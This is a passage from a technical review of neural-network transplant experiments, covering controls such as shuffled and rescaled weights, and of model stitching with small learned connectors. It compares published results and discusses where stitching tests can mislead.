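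The team then gave each layer new random weights with the mean and variance of the pretrained ones. This destroyed every visual feature and still sped up training considerably. They report the speed only as curves, but they give final scores for smaller training sets:

| Training images | Random start | Same mean and variance | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
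| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 |

The statistics alone kept 73% of the benefit with 10,000 images and half of it with 50,000. With 100,000 images, there was almost no benefit to keep.

Raghu and colleagues also shuffled the pretrained weights, which preserves their whole distribution and not just its mean and variance. The network learned about as fast as it did with redrawn weights. Any further speed-up from the intact weights must therefore come from their arrangement.

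Copying only the lowest layers gave most of the speed-up, and the first layer contributed more than any later step. But the team got the same effect by replacing that layer with Gabor filters, simple striped patterns generated by a short formula. So the arrangement of the first layer's weights mattered, but a network didn't have to learn it from photographs. Shuffling alone would not have shown this, because it destroys general-purpose patterns along with specific knowledge.

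### A benefit in one number

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, ran a similar test on T5-Small, an encoder-decoder language model with 60 million weights. They trained the donor on the Set task, which is to remove repeated symbols from a sequence. They replaced each weight matrix with random values that matched the mean and standard deviation of the donor's matrix, and trained the resulting model on six tasks. The scores are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row.

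| New task | Random start | Set statistics only | Full Set donor | Donor trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 18.9 | 29.4 | 32.8 | 35.8 |
| Turning requests into commands | 38.6 | 67.3 | 71.7 | 81.0 |
| Turning questions into database queries | 25.8 | 63.0 | 73.6 | 82.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 16.0 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 77.4 |
| Translating Java into C# | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 61.2 |
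| Predicting chemical reactants | 39.0 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 43.5 |

Wu and colleagues report that the statistics alone provided 39% of the web-text donor's pretraining benefit, averaged over the tasks. The statistics came from the Set donor, which achieved 65% when transferred in full, so they account for about three-fifths of that donor's own benefit. The share of the web-text donor's benefit varied widely between tasks, from 68% for turning requests into commands to 25% for reading comprehension and none for chemistry.

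Rescaling all the weights together, with one shared spread for the whole model and one shared value for normalisation, gave little or no improvement in most cases. The useful information was in the relative scales of different kinds of weights.

The team then rescaled one kind of weight at a time. Rescaling the attention matrices, the MLPs or the normalisation before the MLPs did little. Rescaling the normalisation before attention had a larger effect. Its weights normally start at 1.0 but averaged below 0.4 in most layers of the synthetic donors. Starting all of them at 0.2, with everything else random, provided 21% of the web-text donor's benefit. It raised the summarising score from 18.9 to 28.2 and the score for turning requests into commands from 38.6 to 56.4. The best value varied by task, and starting at 0.05 gave a lower score on the command task than the default did.

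Wu and colleagues don't establish why a lower value helps, but one effect is that the network starts by spreading its attention widely instead of concentrating it on arbitrary tokens. Self-attention scores two tokens by multiplying a query from one by a key from the other, and the normalisation weight scales both. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.2 therefore divides this part of the score by 25. If two tokens score 5 and 0, attention splits 99% to 1%. After the change, they score 0.2 and 0, and attention splits 55% to 45%.

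This experiment traces a benefit to one component, but that component supplies only a single number, which anyone could set by hand. This casts some doubt on the shrunken BERT result in the previous section, where pretrained normalisation weights alone supplied half the gain. Replacing the weights in each normalisation layer with their average would show how much of that gain came from scale alone.

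### Speed and final accuracy come apart

In the block-shuffling experiment from the first section, Neyshabur and colleagues changed the recipient's images instead of the donor's weights. Pretrained networks kept most of their training speed, but for photographs and clip art, their advantage in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the network had been reusing visual features. The advantage did not shrink for quick line drawings, which look little like photographs even before shuffling.

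They also started from earlier checkpoints of the pretraining run. The gain in training speed levelled off at around checkpoint 10, while final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about checkpoint 60. This difference suggests that whatever makes training faster is partly separate from the features that make the finished network more accurate.

Neyshabur and colleagues attribute a significant part of the benefit, especially in speed, to the distribution of pixel values, which shuffling preserves, but they give no percentage. The experiment can't distinguish knowledge of pixel values from well-scaled weights, since either might help a network learn shuffled images quickly. Training a network with redrawn weights on the same shuffled images would help separate the two.

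Their loss-barrier test requires more than well-scaled weights. It blends the weights of two trained networks, as in the first section, and a drop in accuracy partway between them indicates a barrier. Without a barrier, the networks lie in the same basin, a region of weights where the loss stays low. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights shared a basin, while two trained from the same random weights did not. Some blends of fine-tuned networks performed slightly better than both originals.

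The two random-start networks began with identical weights, and therefore identical scales, so a shared scale doesn't keep two training runs in the same basin. The pretrained weights were close to where fine-tuning ended. On clip art, the distance from the pretrained weights was 157 for fine-tuned weights and 812 for weights trained from scratch. Neyshabur and colleagues left open how little of the pretrained weights a network needs to stay in their basin.

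### The controls on procedural pretraining

Jiang and colleagues applied three of the four controls to their small procedural models and concluded that rescaled weights can't explain the gains. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten seeds. The row for shuffled training sequences comes from a separate full-transfer experiment that used some different donors.

| Starting weights | Haystack | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
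|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact donor | 98.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 98.7 |
| Donor with shuffled weights | 17.2 | 61.0 | 82.9 | 94.2 |
| Donor with noise of 0.01 | 98.6 | 77.6 | 74.0 | 96.0 |
| Donor with noise of 0.05 | 50.8 | 62.1 | 91.0 | 71.9 |
| Donor with noise of 0.10 | 32.9 | 56.4 | 83.6 | 37.9 |
| Donor trained on shuffled sequences | 10.3 | 52.0 | 65.0 | 69.9 |
| Random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |

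The conclusion holds for Haystack and addition. Shuffling the weights left only about 7% of the benefit on each, so nearly all of it depended on how the weights were arranged. On Haystack, adding noise of 0.05 also removed more than half the benefit.

Sorting is a clear exception, since shuffled weights kept 72% of the benefit. The results for reversed addition don't support any conclusion, because scores varied by more than 20 points between seeds in several rows and moderate noise appeared to improve the donor.

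The noise results have another problem, which is that noise changes the scale too. If a layer's weights have standard deviation σ and the noise has standard deviation s, the noisy weights have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²). With σ = 0.05 and s = 0.10 this is 0.11, more than double the original. That could be why the noisiest sorting model scored 37.9%, far below a random start, while shuffling did little harm. A fairer version would shrink the original weights as it adds noise:

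new weight = μ + √(1 − t)·(w − μ) + √t·σ·z

Here w is the old weight, μ is the layer's mean weight, z is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and t runs from 0 (intact) to 1 (redrawn). The mean and variance stay the same for every t, so any loss of accuracy comes from losing the arrangement of the weights.

Donors trained on shuffled sequences did no better than a random start on any of these four tasks, so training on the same symbols helps only if their order contains something to learn. But this control doesn't rule out scale, because a donor with nothing to learn may end up with badly scaled weights. On sorting, a properly trained donor whose weights were then shuffled reached 94.2%, while a donor trained on shuffled sequences reached 69.9%. Learning a structured task had apparently given the weights a useful distribution, which survived even though shuffling the weights destroyed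 the solution.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether pretraining helps simply by making attention sharper. They measured the sharpness of each head by its entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token i. A head that looks at one token has an entropy of 0, and a head that spreads its attention has a high entropy. In a Haystack model whose donor had learned to simulate a stack (a list that adds and removes items at one end), five of the eight heads had an entropy near 0.8 and the other three were near 3.0. Transferring only the three sharpest heads worked as well as transferring all the attention weights, or better. Transferring the three least sharp ones helped no more than random attention.

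The team then trained a network from a random start with a penalty that pushed three heads towards an entropy of 0.8. This network did much worse on Haystack than the one with the pretrained heads. A head can attend sharply to the wrong token. For example, a head that always attends to the first token is perfectly sharp but useless for finding a value in the middle of a list.

### Why the verdicts differ

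The studies measured different benefits. In the retina experiments, networks with a random start eventually reached nearly the same score, so pretraining mostly saved training time, which weight sizes can easily affect. Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy after 10,000 steps, when networks with a random start had hardly begun to solve Haystack. Better-sized weights might help a network learn the required retrieval sooner, but they did not help enough in this experiment.

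The share of the benefit that statistics explain also depends on how good the ordinary random start is. Changing one default value in T5-Small recovers a fifth of the benefit of pretraining, and that fifth reflects the weakness of the default more than the strength of the donor. Depth may also matter, since Raghu and colleagues found that redrawn weights helped their smaller, shallower networks less. The procedural models had only two layers, which leaves less for better scaling to fix.

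Another possible reason is the way the teams built their controls. Wu and colleagues kept a separate scale for every matrix. When they instead used one scale for all the matrices in a layer, the results were erratic, and in one case the benefit vanished. Jiang and colleagues describe their shuffling as layer by layer. If this let weights move between matrices in the same layer, the shuffle also destroyed some useful scales, and the test understates what scale contributes.

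The effect of shuffling depends on the task, even within one study. In the 2025 version of the procedural work, Shinnick and colleagues found that language modelling, like sorting, tolerated shuffled weights fairly well, and they concluded that some tasks benefit partly from adjusted magnitudes. The 2026 version states its conclusion more generally, but its shuffle and noise results cover only the four small tasks in the table. The previous section described how MLPs trained on rows of symbols help a model learn English, and these results leave open whether some of that help comes from scale. Shuffling the transferred MLPs would test this.

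### How much untrained weights can do

Shuffling a trained network's weights usually ruins it. *Train-by-Reconnect* (2020) does the reverse with an algorithm called LaPerm, which trains a network by only rearranging its random initial weights. With a suitable architecture, this is enough for the network to perform well, although the best results still require adjusting the weights' values. Rearranging the weights doesn't change their mean, variance or distribution, so one can't tell from these statistics whether a network has learned anything.

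Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, froze the query and key weights of a transformer at their random starting values and trained everything else. In a second model, they replaced attention with a fixed random mixture that was the same for every input. The first two rows of the table show the loss on text, where lower is better, and the last two show accuracy.

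| Test | Fully trained | Random queries and keys | Fixed random mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, loss | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Educational web text, loss | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Retrieving one of up to 30 values | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of earlier tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |

On the web text, the model with random queries and keys gave the correct token about 90% of the probability that the fully trained model gave it. It also formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Attention with random queries and keys still depends on its input, so the trainable parts can learn token vectors that make the random comparison pick out the right tokens. The fixed mixture ignores its input, so it fails at retrieval whatever vectors the trainable parts learn.

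If a hybrid with a donor's query and key weights models language well, that is therefore weak evidence that those weights hold knowledge of language, unless it clearly beats the same hybrid with random query and key weights. The ordinary transformer may still depend heavily on its learned query and key weights. Dong and colleagues trained their networks around the random weights from the beginning, and putting random weights into a finished network would be a much harsher test.

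Frozen random weights do more harm in some modules than in others. When models were trained to memorise about 262,000 arbitrary pairs, the fully trained model recalled all of them, the one with frozen random queries and keys recalled 69%, and the one with frozen random MLPs recalled 19%. Freezing the MLPs removes half the trainable weights, but that model also stored fewer bits per trainable weight (1.13, compared with 2.25 for the model with random queries and keys and 2.98 for the fully trained model).

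### The controls a transplant claim needs

Each control below rules out a different explanation for a successful transplant, provided that the intact module clearly does better than the control.

| Control | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| An untrained module in the same place, with the same further training | The rest of the network learned the skill without the module's help |
| A random start with well-chosen scales | The ordinary random start was just poor |
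| The donor's weights, shuffled within each matrix | The sizes and spread of the weights explain the benefit |
| New weights with each matrix's mean and variance | Two numbers per matrix explain the benefit |
| Increasing noise, with the mean and variance held constant | A rough outline of the arrangement is enough |
| A donor trained on shuffled data | Any training on the same symbols would have helped |
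| A module built by formula, such as Gabor filters | A general-purpose pattern is enough, with nothing specific to the donor's data |

An untrained module is the most common of these controls, but it is not enough by itself. In the Collatz study, for example, the frozen random encoder had the scales of an untrained network, so scale may have contributed to the 69-point gap between it and the trained encoder. Shuffling the trained encoder's weights would show whether it did. Scale could matter more in that study than in selective transfer, because further training can't correct a frozen module's weights.

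The learning rate also needs to be tuned separately for each control, because a shuffled module may need a different rate from an intact one. Without separate searches, some of the difference between their results could come from the learning rate. Wu and colleagues chose the rate that worked best from a random start and used it for every other start, which if anything favours the random start.

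## Joining two trained networks with a small learned connector

Much of the difficulty in the last three sections came from training after the transplant, when the hybrid could learn the skill itself. Stitching limits this learning by freezing both networks and training only a small connector between them. It can join networks from separate training runs, so researchers have often used it to ask whether two networks store the same information at the same depth.

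### The formula

Call the donor A and the recipient B (papers on stitching usually call them the sender and the receiver). The hybrid runs an input x through A's early layers, passes the result through a connector s, and feeds that into B's late layers:

hybrid(x) = B_late( s( A_early(x) ) )

Training changes only s, which is usually an affine map, s(h) = W·h + b. It forms weighted sums of A's activations and adds a constant to each. In image networks, this map is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same W and b at every position in the image. In transformers, the same W and b apply to every token.

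The result is usually a stitching penalty, the accuracy lost relative to B:

penalty = lowest error of the hybrid over all allowed s − error of B

If B gets 8% of images wrong and the best hybrid gets 10% wrong, the penalty is 2 points. A negative penalty means that B's late layers do better with A's early layers than with their own.

The connector corrects for the harmless mismatches described in the first section, where two networks kept the same value in different slots. Independently trained networks don't work together without one. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the method. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined two image classifiers without a connector, the hybrid got more than 99% of images wrong.

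### Why the connector has to be weak

An early layer, even one with random weights, preserves most of the information in the image. A connector with many layers could learn the whole task from that information and produce output that B could easily label, so the hybrid would work regardless of what A had learned. A 1×1 convolution between layers of 64 channels has only 4,160 parameters, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. It can reorder, rescale and mix channels, but it can't compare one part of an image with another.

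Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe stitching as a compromise between plugging A's layers directly into B and fine-tuning the whole hybrid. In their tests, fine-tuning could fail to distinguish a trained donor from a random one. They checked that their connector was weak enough by stitching an untrained network into a trained one. The loss in performance was large, especially at the later layers.

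Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, ran this random control on many pairs of small ResNets and found that a few of the earliest joins worked quite well with a random donor, probably because a connector can undo one or two random layers. A good stitch at the first layer is therefore weak evidence that training put anything useful there.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) suggests using a random donor to measure how much unwanted learning the connector does, but reports no experiments. Suppose a trained donor reaches 90% on a ten-class task and a random donor reaches 60% at the same join. Guessing would give 10%, so 50 of the trained donor's 80 points above chance can be reached without any training in the donor.

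Even an affine connector is powerful near the network's output. If the join comes just before B's final linear classifier, the connector and classifier together form a single linear classifier on A's activations, so the stitch is a linear probe of A. Insulla and colleagues prove that the stitching error there depends only on A, and not on B's knowledge, under conditions that ordinary classifiers should normally meet.

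### Training on labels or matching activations

There are two main ways to find s. In task-loss matching, researchers train it on labelled examples to make the hybrid's answers correct. In direct matching, they ignore the labels and fit A's activations to the ones B produces for the same inputs:

minimise the average of ‖W·A_early(x) + b − B_early(x)‖² over inputs x

This is ordinary linear regression, which a computer can solve in one step from a few hundred images or fewer. The researchers don't use B's late layers until they test the hybrid.

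The two methods can select very different connectors. Say B labels an image "cat" when a certain unit exceeds 1, and for one cat picture that unit is normally at 1.1.

| Connector's output for the unit | Distance from B's usual value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Not cat |
| 5.0 | 3.9 | Cat |

Direct matching selects 0.9, which is close but gives the wrong answer. Task-loss matching selects 5.0, which gives the right answer, but the unit may never take that value in B.

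*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods on pairs of networks that differed only in their random start. Task-loss matching brought a 20-layer ResNet close to its full accuracy at nearly every layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but the hybrid's accuracy collapsed at several others. The most stable results came from starting with the direct match and then training on the task, as later studies often do. As accuracy rose during that training, the connector's output usually became less similar to B's own activations.

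### The founding results

Lenc and Vedaldi took AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with a 43% error rate, and replaced its first layers with those of three other networks. One had also been trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a dataset of scene photographs), and one on both. They trained the connectors using ImageNet labels. The table gives the hybrids' error rates in per cent.

| Last layer taken from the donor | ImageNet donor | Places donor | Donor trained on both |
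|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Convolution 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| Convolution 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| Convolution 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| Convolution 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

The first two layers were almost interchangeable whatever the donor had learned, while using the fifth layer of the Places network reduced performance by 22 points. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers represent images in a general-purpose way and later ones are more specific to the task. Yosinski and colleagues froze some layers, retrained the rest, and reached a similar conclusion the same year.

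Bansal and colleagues made a broader claim. They contrasted two possibilities. Successful networks might all be different inside, like snowflakes, or they might all arrive at roughly the same internal representations. They favoured the latter on three kinds of evidence:

- Networks that differed only in their random start could be joined at any layer for at most about 3 points of extra error. This held for several kinds of CIFAR-10 classifier, including a 164-layer ResNet and a vision transformer.
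- ImageNet networks that had learned their features without labels could replace the early layers of a network trained with labels, for at most about 5 points.
- Better donors improved weaker recipients. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of one trained on 10,000, and longer training and wider layers had similar effects.

Csiszárik and colleagues, working independently, also matched every pair of ordinary image networks they tried. Their worst results came from joining networks after the first convolution of the 20-layer ResNet, and those hybrids still reached 80% of the recipient's accuracy.

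These results show that separately trained networks don't usually require completely different inputs halfway through. Bansal and colleagues went further and described such networks' internal representations as essentially equivalent. That conclusion assumes that the connector only translates between their representations.

### Late layers also fit into early ones

Bansal and colleagues had joined only corresponding layers, such as the fifth block of A to the sixth block of B. Hernandez and colleagues trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each with 10 to 18 layers, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other one. If each layer holds its own kind of information, a donor block should fit best at about the same depth in the recipient and poorly elsewhere.

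Donor layers worked almost anywhere in the recipient at or before their own relative depth. For example, a block three-quarters of the way through the donor worked at the recipient's three-quarter point, at its halfway point and near its input, often with close to 90% accuracy. Stitching an early donor layer into a late recipient layer generally failed.

The failures are easy to explain, because such a hybrid skips the middle of both networks and an affine map can't replace the skipped layers' computation. The successes are more surprising, because a late layer has supposedly discarded much of the image detail that the recipient's early layers normally work on.

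Hernandez and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Late layers might keep far more detail than people assume, or the connector might produce artificial activations that happen to make the recipient give the right label. To test the second, they measured how far the connectors' outputs were from the recipient's usual activations, and did the same for connectors trained to imitate those activations. The task-trained connectors' outputs were usually further away, but the gap wasn't large or consistent enough to settle the question.

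### Activations the recipient never normally produces

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found a better test. For each layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they trained a detector to distinguish the activations that CIFAR-10 images normally produce there from those that unrelated images produce. They then ran the detectors on the output of connectors trained on the task. In many cases the detectors could distinguish this output almost perfectly from normal activations, even though the hybrid networks were very accurate.

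The main exceptions were joins between an early layer and itself or its counterpart in another network. At later layers, connectors between exact counterparts also produced abnormal activations. This sometimes happened even when Balogh and Jelasity stitched a layer to itself. In that case the connector initially changed nothing, which would have been perfect, but training on the labels moved it away from that starting point.

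They also tested whether they could use stitching to identify the right layer. For each layer, they looked for the layer that formed the most accurate hybrid with it. This should be the same layer within a single network, or the layer at the same position in another network of the same design. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method succeeded.

| Method | ResNet, same network | Vision transformer, same network | ResNet, two networks | Vision transformer, two networks |
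|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| Guessing | 13 | 8 | 13 | 8 |

The 24% can be this low because the test exaggerates small differences. Nothing can be more similar to a layer than the layer itself, but if every block gives a hybrid between 99% and 100% accurate, a fraction of a percentage point decides which one ranks first. The detectors are better evidence, because they show directly that the connector has done something other than reproduce the usual activations. The last column also gives reason for caution about direct matching, which did little better than guessing on pairs of vision transformers when scored by accuracy.

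### A colour network joined to a digit classifier

A stitch might work even when A and B have learned nothing in common, if the connector can steer B towards the right labels with unnatural activations. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases where they knew what each network had learned.

They started with handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so either the shape or the colour was enough to identify the digit. One network had learned to classify only by colour and another only by shape. At every join they tested, putting the colour network's early layers into the shape network produced a hybrid that was more accurate than the shape network itself.

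The colour network might still have passed on the digit's shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain patches of colour, with no digits, to train the donor and to train and test the connector. The recipient was an ordinary classifier of grey digits that scored 99.0% on its own task. The hybrid scored 100% at every layer.

The two percentages come from different tasks, and sorting ten colours is easier than reading digits, so the extra point means little. The more important result is that a network trained only on digits assigned colours to the right classes, for example by outputting "0" for red. The images contained no digits, so the two networks can't have been sharing information about shape.

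Smith and colleagues then ran a test without a donor. They picked ten random lists of numbers, one for each class, and added noise to make thousands of variations on each. This clustered noise also fitted the digit classifier perfectly.

The researchers tried the same idea with larger networks, all ResNet-50s. "Stylised" images are ImageNet photographs repainted so that texture no longer indicates the class, which encourages a network to rely on shape. The table gives the accuracy of each join in per cent, with the researchers' baseline.

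| Donor → recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → stylised images | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylised images → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

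The birdsong result is the most striking, but it is weaker evidence than the clustered noise result. The recipient had learned to identify ten kinds of bird from pictures of their songs, and the connector was trained so that the hybrid would sort photographs into ten ImageNet classes. The hybrid beat the baseline only at the final classifier, where the birdsong network contributes a single linear layer. As explained above, that amounts to a linear probe of the ImageNet network, which would be expected to tell ImageNet classes apart. By contrast, from the third block onwards, the clustered noise had to pass through several frozen blocks trained only on photographs.

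### How separate classes and labels can be enough

A small example shows how a connector can join unrelated networks. Suppose A's activations are about (5, 0) for a red patch and (0, 5) for a green one. B's activations are about (1, 2) for a handwritten 0 and (3, −1) for a handwritten 1, and its late layers turn these into the right labels. The connector

W = [[0.2, 0.6], [0.4, −0.2]]

joins them:

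| Input | A's activations | After the connector | B's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red patch | (5, 0) | (1, 2) | 0 |
| Green patch | (0, 5) | (3, −1) | 1 |

W has four numbers and contains no information about shapes. It works because A had already put the two colours in different places and the labels specified where each one should go. A linear map can send any ten activation patterns to any ten targets, provided that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Layers with dozens or hundreds of channels can easily meet this condition. So if a layer gathers the examples of each class into a tight cluster, a connector trained on labels can move the clusters to wherever B gives the desired answers.

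Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by spreading out their clusters of noise. The accuracy of the hybrids fell as the clusters began to overlap.

The activations a connector passes on needn't resemble natural ones. At an early join, a plain patch of colour gives nearly the same activations everywhere except at its edges, and a 1×1 convolution treats every position alike, so it can't turn the patch into the shape of a 0 for the digit classifier. The classifier must have been giving the right labels to nearly uniform patterns, unlike anything a digit produces, which fits the results from Balogh and Jelasity's detectors.

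In another test, Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two and stitched it back together, but shifted every label by one, so the correct answer for a picture of a 7 became "8". The hybrids learned the shifted labels too, especially at later joins. Both halves came from the same network and already fitted together perfectly, so the connector must have rearranged the classes. A control with a random donor wouldn't expose this problem, because it tests whether the connector can create separate classes from untrained features, not whether it can relabel classes that the donor has already separated.

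The same experiments undermine the claim that a hybrid outperforms the original network only if the donor has the better representation. On the coloured digits, the colour network's layers improved the shape network, and at some joins the shape network's layers improved the colour network. They can't both have the better representation. Stitching a network to itself could also raise its accuracy, so some of the improvement must come from training the connector.

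### What a successful stitch does establish

There is still a valid conclusion to draw from a task-trained stitch. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, express it through usable information, which is information that a predictor of limited power can extract. They prove that, for a fixed recipient and a fixed family of connectors,

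usable information missing from A = the larger of 0 and (lowest loss of the hybrid − loss of B)

If a hybrid does as well as B, then A's layer separates this task's classes, on this data, in a form that the connector and B's late layers can use. The result doesn't show which image features A used to separate them.

By this definition, the colour and shape networks are similar on the coloured digits, since each supplies everything needed to give the label. Smith and colleagues reserve the word "similar" for networks that respond to the same patterns in the input. Much of the disagreement about stitching is over which kind of similarity an experiment is meant to show. The stricter sense is usually the relevant one for locating knowledge, because a claim that two networks both store digit shapes in their third layer is a claim about which patterns they respond to.

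Almudévar and Ortega stitch in both directions and take the worse score, because A may contain everything B has and more. They also point out that similarity on a detailed task carries over to a coarser version of it, but not the other way round. Two networks may be interchangeable for telling animals from vehicles when only one of them can tell cats from dogs. Testing both directions wouldn't reliably separate the colour and shape networks, though, because they stitched successfully both ways at some layers.

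### Stricter tests

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching, which trains the connector to reproduce B's activations, so it has no labels to exploit. When direct matching produced an accurate hybrid in their experiments, the detectors also classified the activations as normal.

Insulla and colleagues give a mathematical reason to trust a good direct match. Let R be B's own squared error, D the squared distance that remains after the best direct match, and κ the most that B's late layers can magnify a difference between two activations. Their bound is equivalent to

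stitching error ≤ (√R + κ·√D)²

With R = 0.04, D = 0.01 and κ = 1, the error is at most 0.09. With κ = 10, the limit rises to 1.44, which guarantees nothing if the outputs lie between 0 and 1. So a close match ensures a working stitch only if the late layers don't magnify small errors much. A hybrid can also work well without the activations matching, as with the colour patches.

Small differences at the join can also grow in practice. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) joined two large vision models, SigLIP2 and DINOv2, trained on different data with different methods. Direct matching left only tiny differences at the join, but when the join was near the input, these grew much larger by the last layer. Matching B's final features instead reduced the error at the last layer and kept the activations at the join about as close as before.

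Direct matching is therefore a harsh test in one respect, because it treats every difference in activations as equally important whether or not B uses it. Training on labels is too lenient, since only the final answer counts. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a middle course called functional latent alignment. The connector has to reproduce B's activations at the join and at every later layer up to the one before the output:

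loss = Σ c_l · ‖hybrid's activations at layer l − B's activations at layer l‖ / ‖B's activations at layer l‖

The weights c_l add up to 1 and are normally equal. Dividing by the size of B's activations stops layers with large values from dominating the sum. An error now adds little to the loss if it barely affects B's next layer, and a lot if later layers magnify it.

None of these objectives solves the colour problem by itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a donor on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour revealed the class. The donor learned little else and did barely better than chance on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Yet it stitched well into a normal CIFAR-10 network at the deeper layers under every objective, including direct matching. This is probably because all pictures of cats produce nearly the same activations deep in a classifier. If a pixel colour always accompanies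 cats in the training images, regression will map that colour to the usual activations for "cat".

To catch such cases, Athanasiadis and colleagues also test what each network ignores:

1. Take a training image x. Start from random noise and adjust it until A's early layers respond almost exactly as they do to x. Call the result x′.
2. Train the connector on images like x′, using B's own response to x′ as the target.
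3. Test the hybrid on ordinary images.

Suppose the donor, A, is a colour network and the input is a red picture of a 0. The matching x′ need only be red, because A ignores shape. B relies on shape and doesn't detect a 0 in x′. The connector therefore learns to map A's representation of red to whatever representation B produces for a shapeless picture, and the hybrid fails on real zeros. If A and B both relied on shape, x′ would have to preserve whatever A needs to recognise a 0, so B would be more likely to recognise it too, and the stitch would work.

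With this change, called invariance-aware stitching, the pixel-trained donor's score fell quickly to chance as more of its layers were used. Scores fell much less for donors that differed from the recipient only in their random initialization. The method also stopped most connectors from exploiting coloured pixels that were absent from both networks' training data, although this worked less well in transformers when the target was only B's final output. Combining the method with training on true labels changes nothing, because A doesn't distinguish x′ from x and both have the same label.

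| What the connector has to reproduce | What a good score indicates | What the test can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct labels | A separates the classes in a usable form | Accepts unrelated cues, rearranged classes and unnatural activations |
| B's activations at the join | A weak map can rebuild them from A's | Rejects networks that differ only where B doesn't care; accepts cues that always occur together |
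| B's activations at the join and after it | B's remaining layers go through nearly their usual steps | Accepts cues that always occur together |
| B's response to images that A can't tell apart | A and B also ignore similar things | May reject networks that agree on ordinary images |

The last entry in the table matters because images like x′ can look like noise, and two networks may respond to them differently while handling every real photograph in the same way. A low score then reflects a real difference between the networks, but one that may never affect their use. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent measure of similarity for deciding which version is right, and they tested only image classifiers.

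### Reading depth from a stitch

A task-trained stitch shows that A separates the classes in a usable form, so one might move the join through the network to find where it starts to work. In the birdsong experiment, accuracy rose from 15% at the first block to 88% at the classifier. The recipient had not been trained on photographs, so the rise seems to show the depth at which the ImageNet network makes its classes easy to separate.

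The clustered noise shows why that reading is risky. Accuracy was under 5% at the first two blocks and 97% at the third, but the classes were separate by construction at every join, so missing information can't explain the low scores. Early joins are harder, either because a 1×1 convolution can't easily control B's first blocks or because the connector needed more than 20 epochs of training.

Mai and colleagues measured how much the training of the connector can matter. Their connector was a small two-layer network, more flexible than an affine map, and the task was to classify satellite images. They either trained it on the labels from a random start or first trained it to reproduce the recipient's final features. These are the accuracies in per cent for DINOv2 as the donor and SigLIP2 as the recipient, both with 24 layers:

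| Connector training | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 25.1 | 39.4 | 52.6 | 62.3 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Final features, then labels | 51.7 | 59.8 | 61.1 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |

Accuracy rises by 43.5 points between layers 2 and 22 when the connector is trained with labels only, but by just 20.1 points with the better training. So more than half the apparent effect of depth came from the difficulty of training a connector through many frozen layers.

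Part of the remaining rise also comes from the connector, since a flexible one can adapt to the new task by itself, and does so more easily on late features. Mai and colleagues controlled for this by inserting the same connector into each model alone. The hybrids beat both single-model versions at every join, so the connector's capacity explains only part of the improvement, and the two models probably contribute different strengths.

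Comparing different donors at the same join is safer than comparing different joins, because the recipient and the difficulty of training stay the same. Bansal and colleagues stitched donors trained with poorer labels into a normal CIFAR-10 network. Some had learned only to tell animals from objects, and others had trained with 10% or 50% of the labels randomised. These donors' layers were as good as the recipient's own in the first half of the network and worse only after that. Donors trained on entirely random labels had worse early layers too. Accurate labels therefore improve mainly the later layers, at least as far as we can detect with a connector trained on the correct labels.

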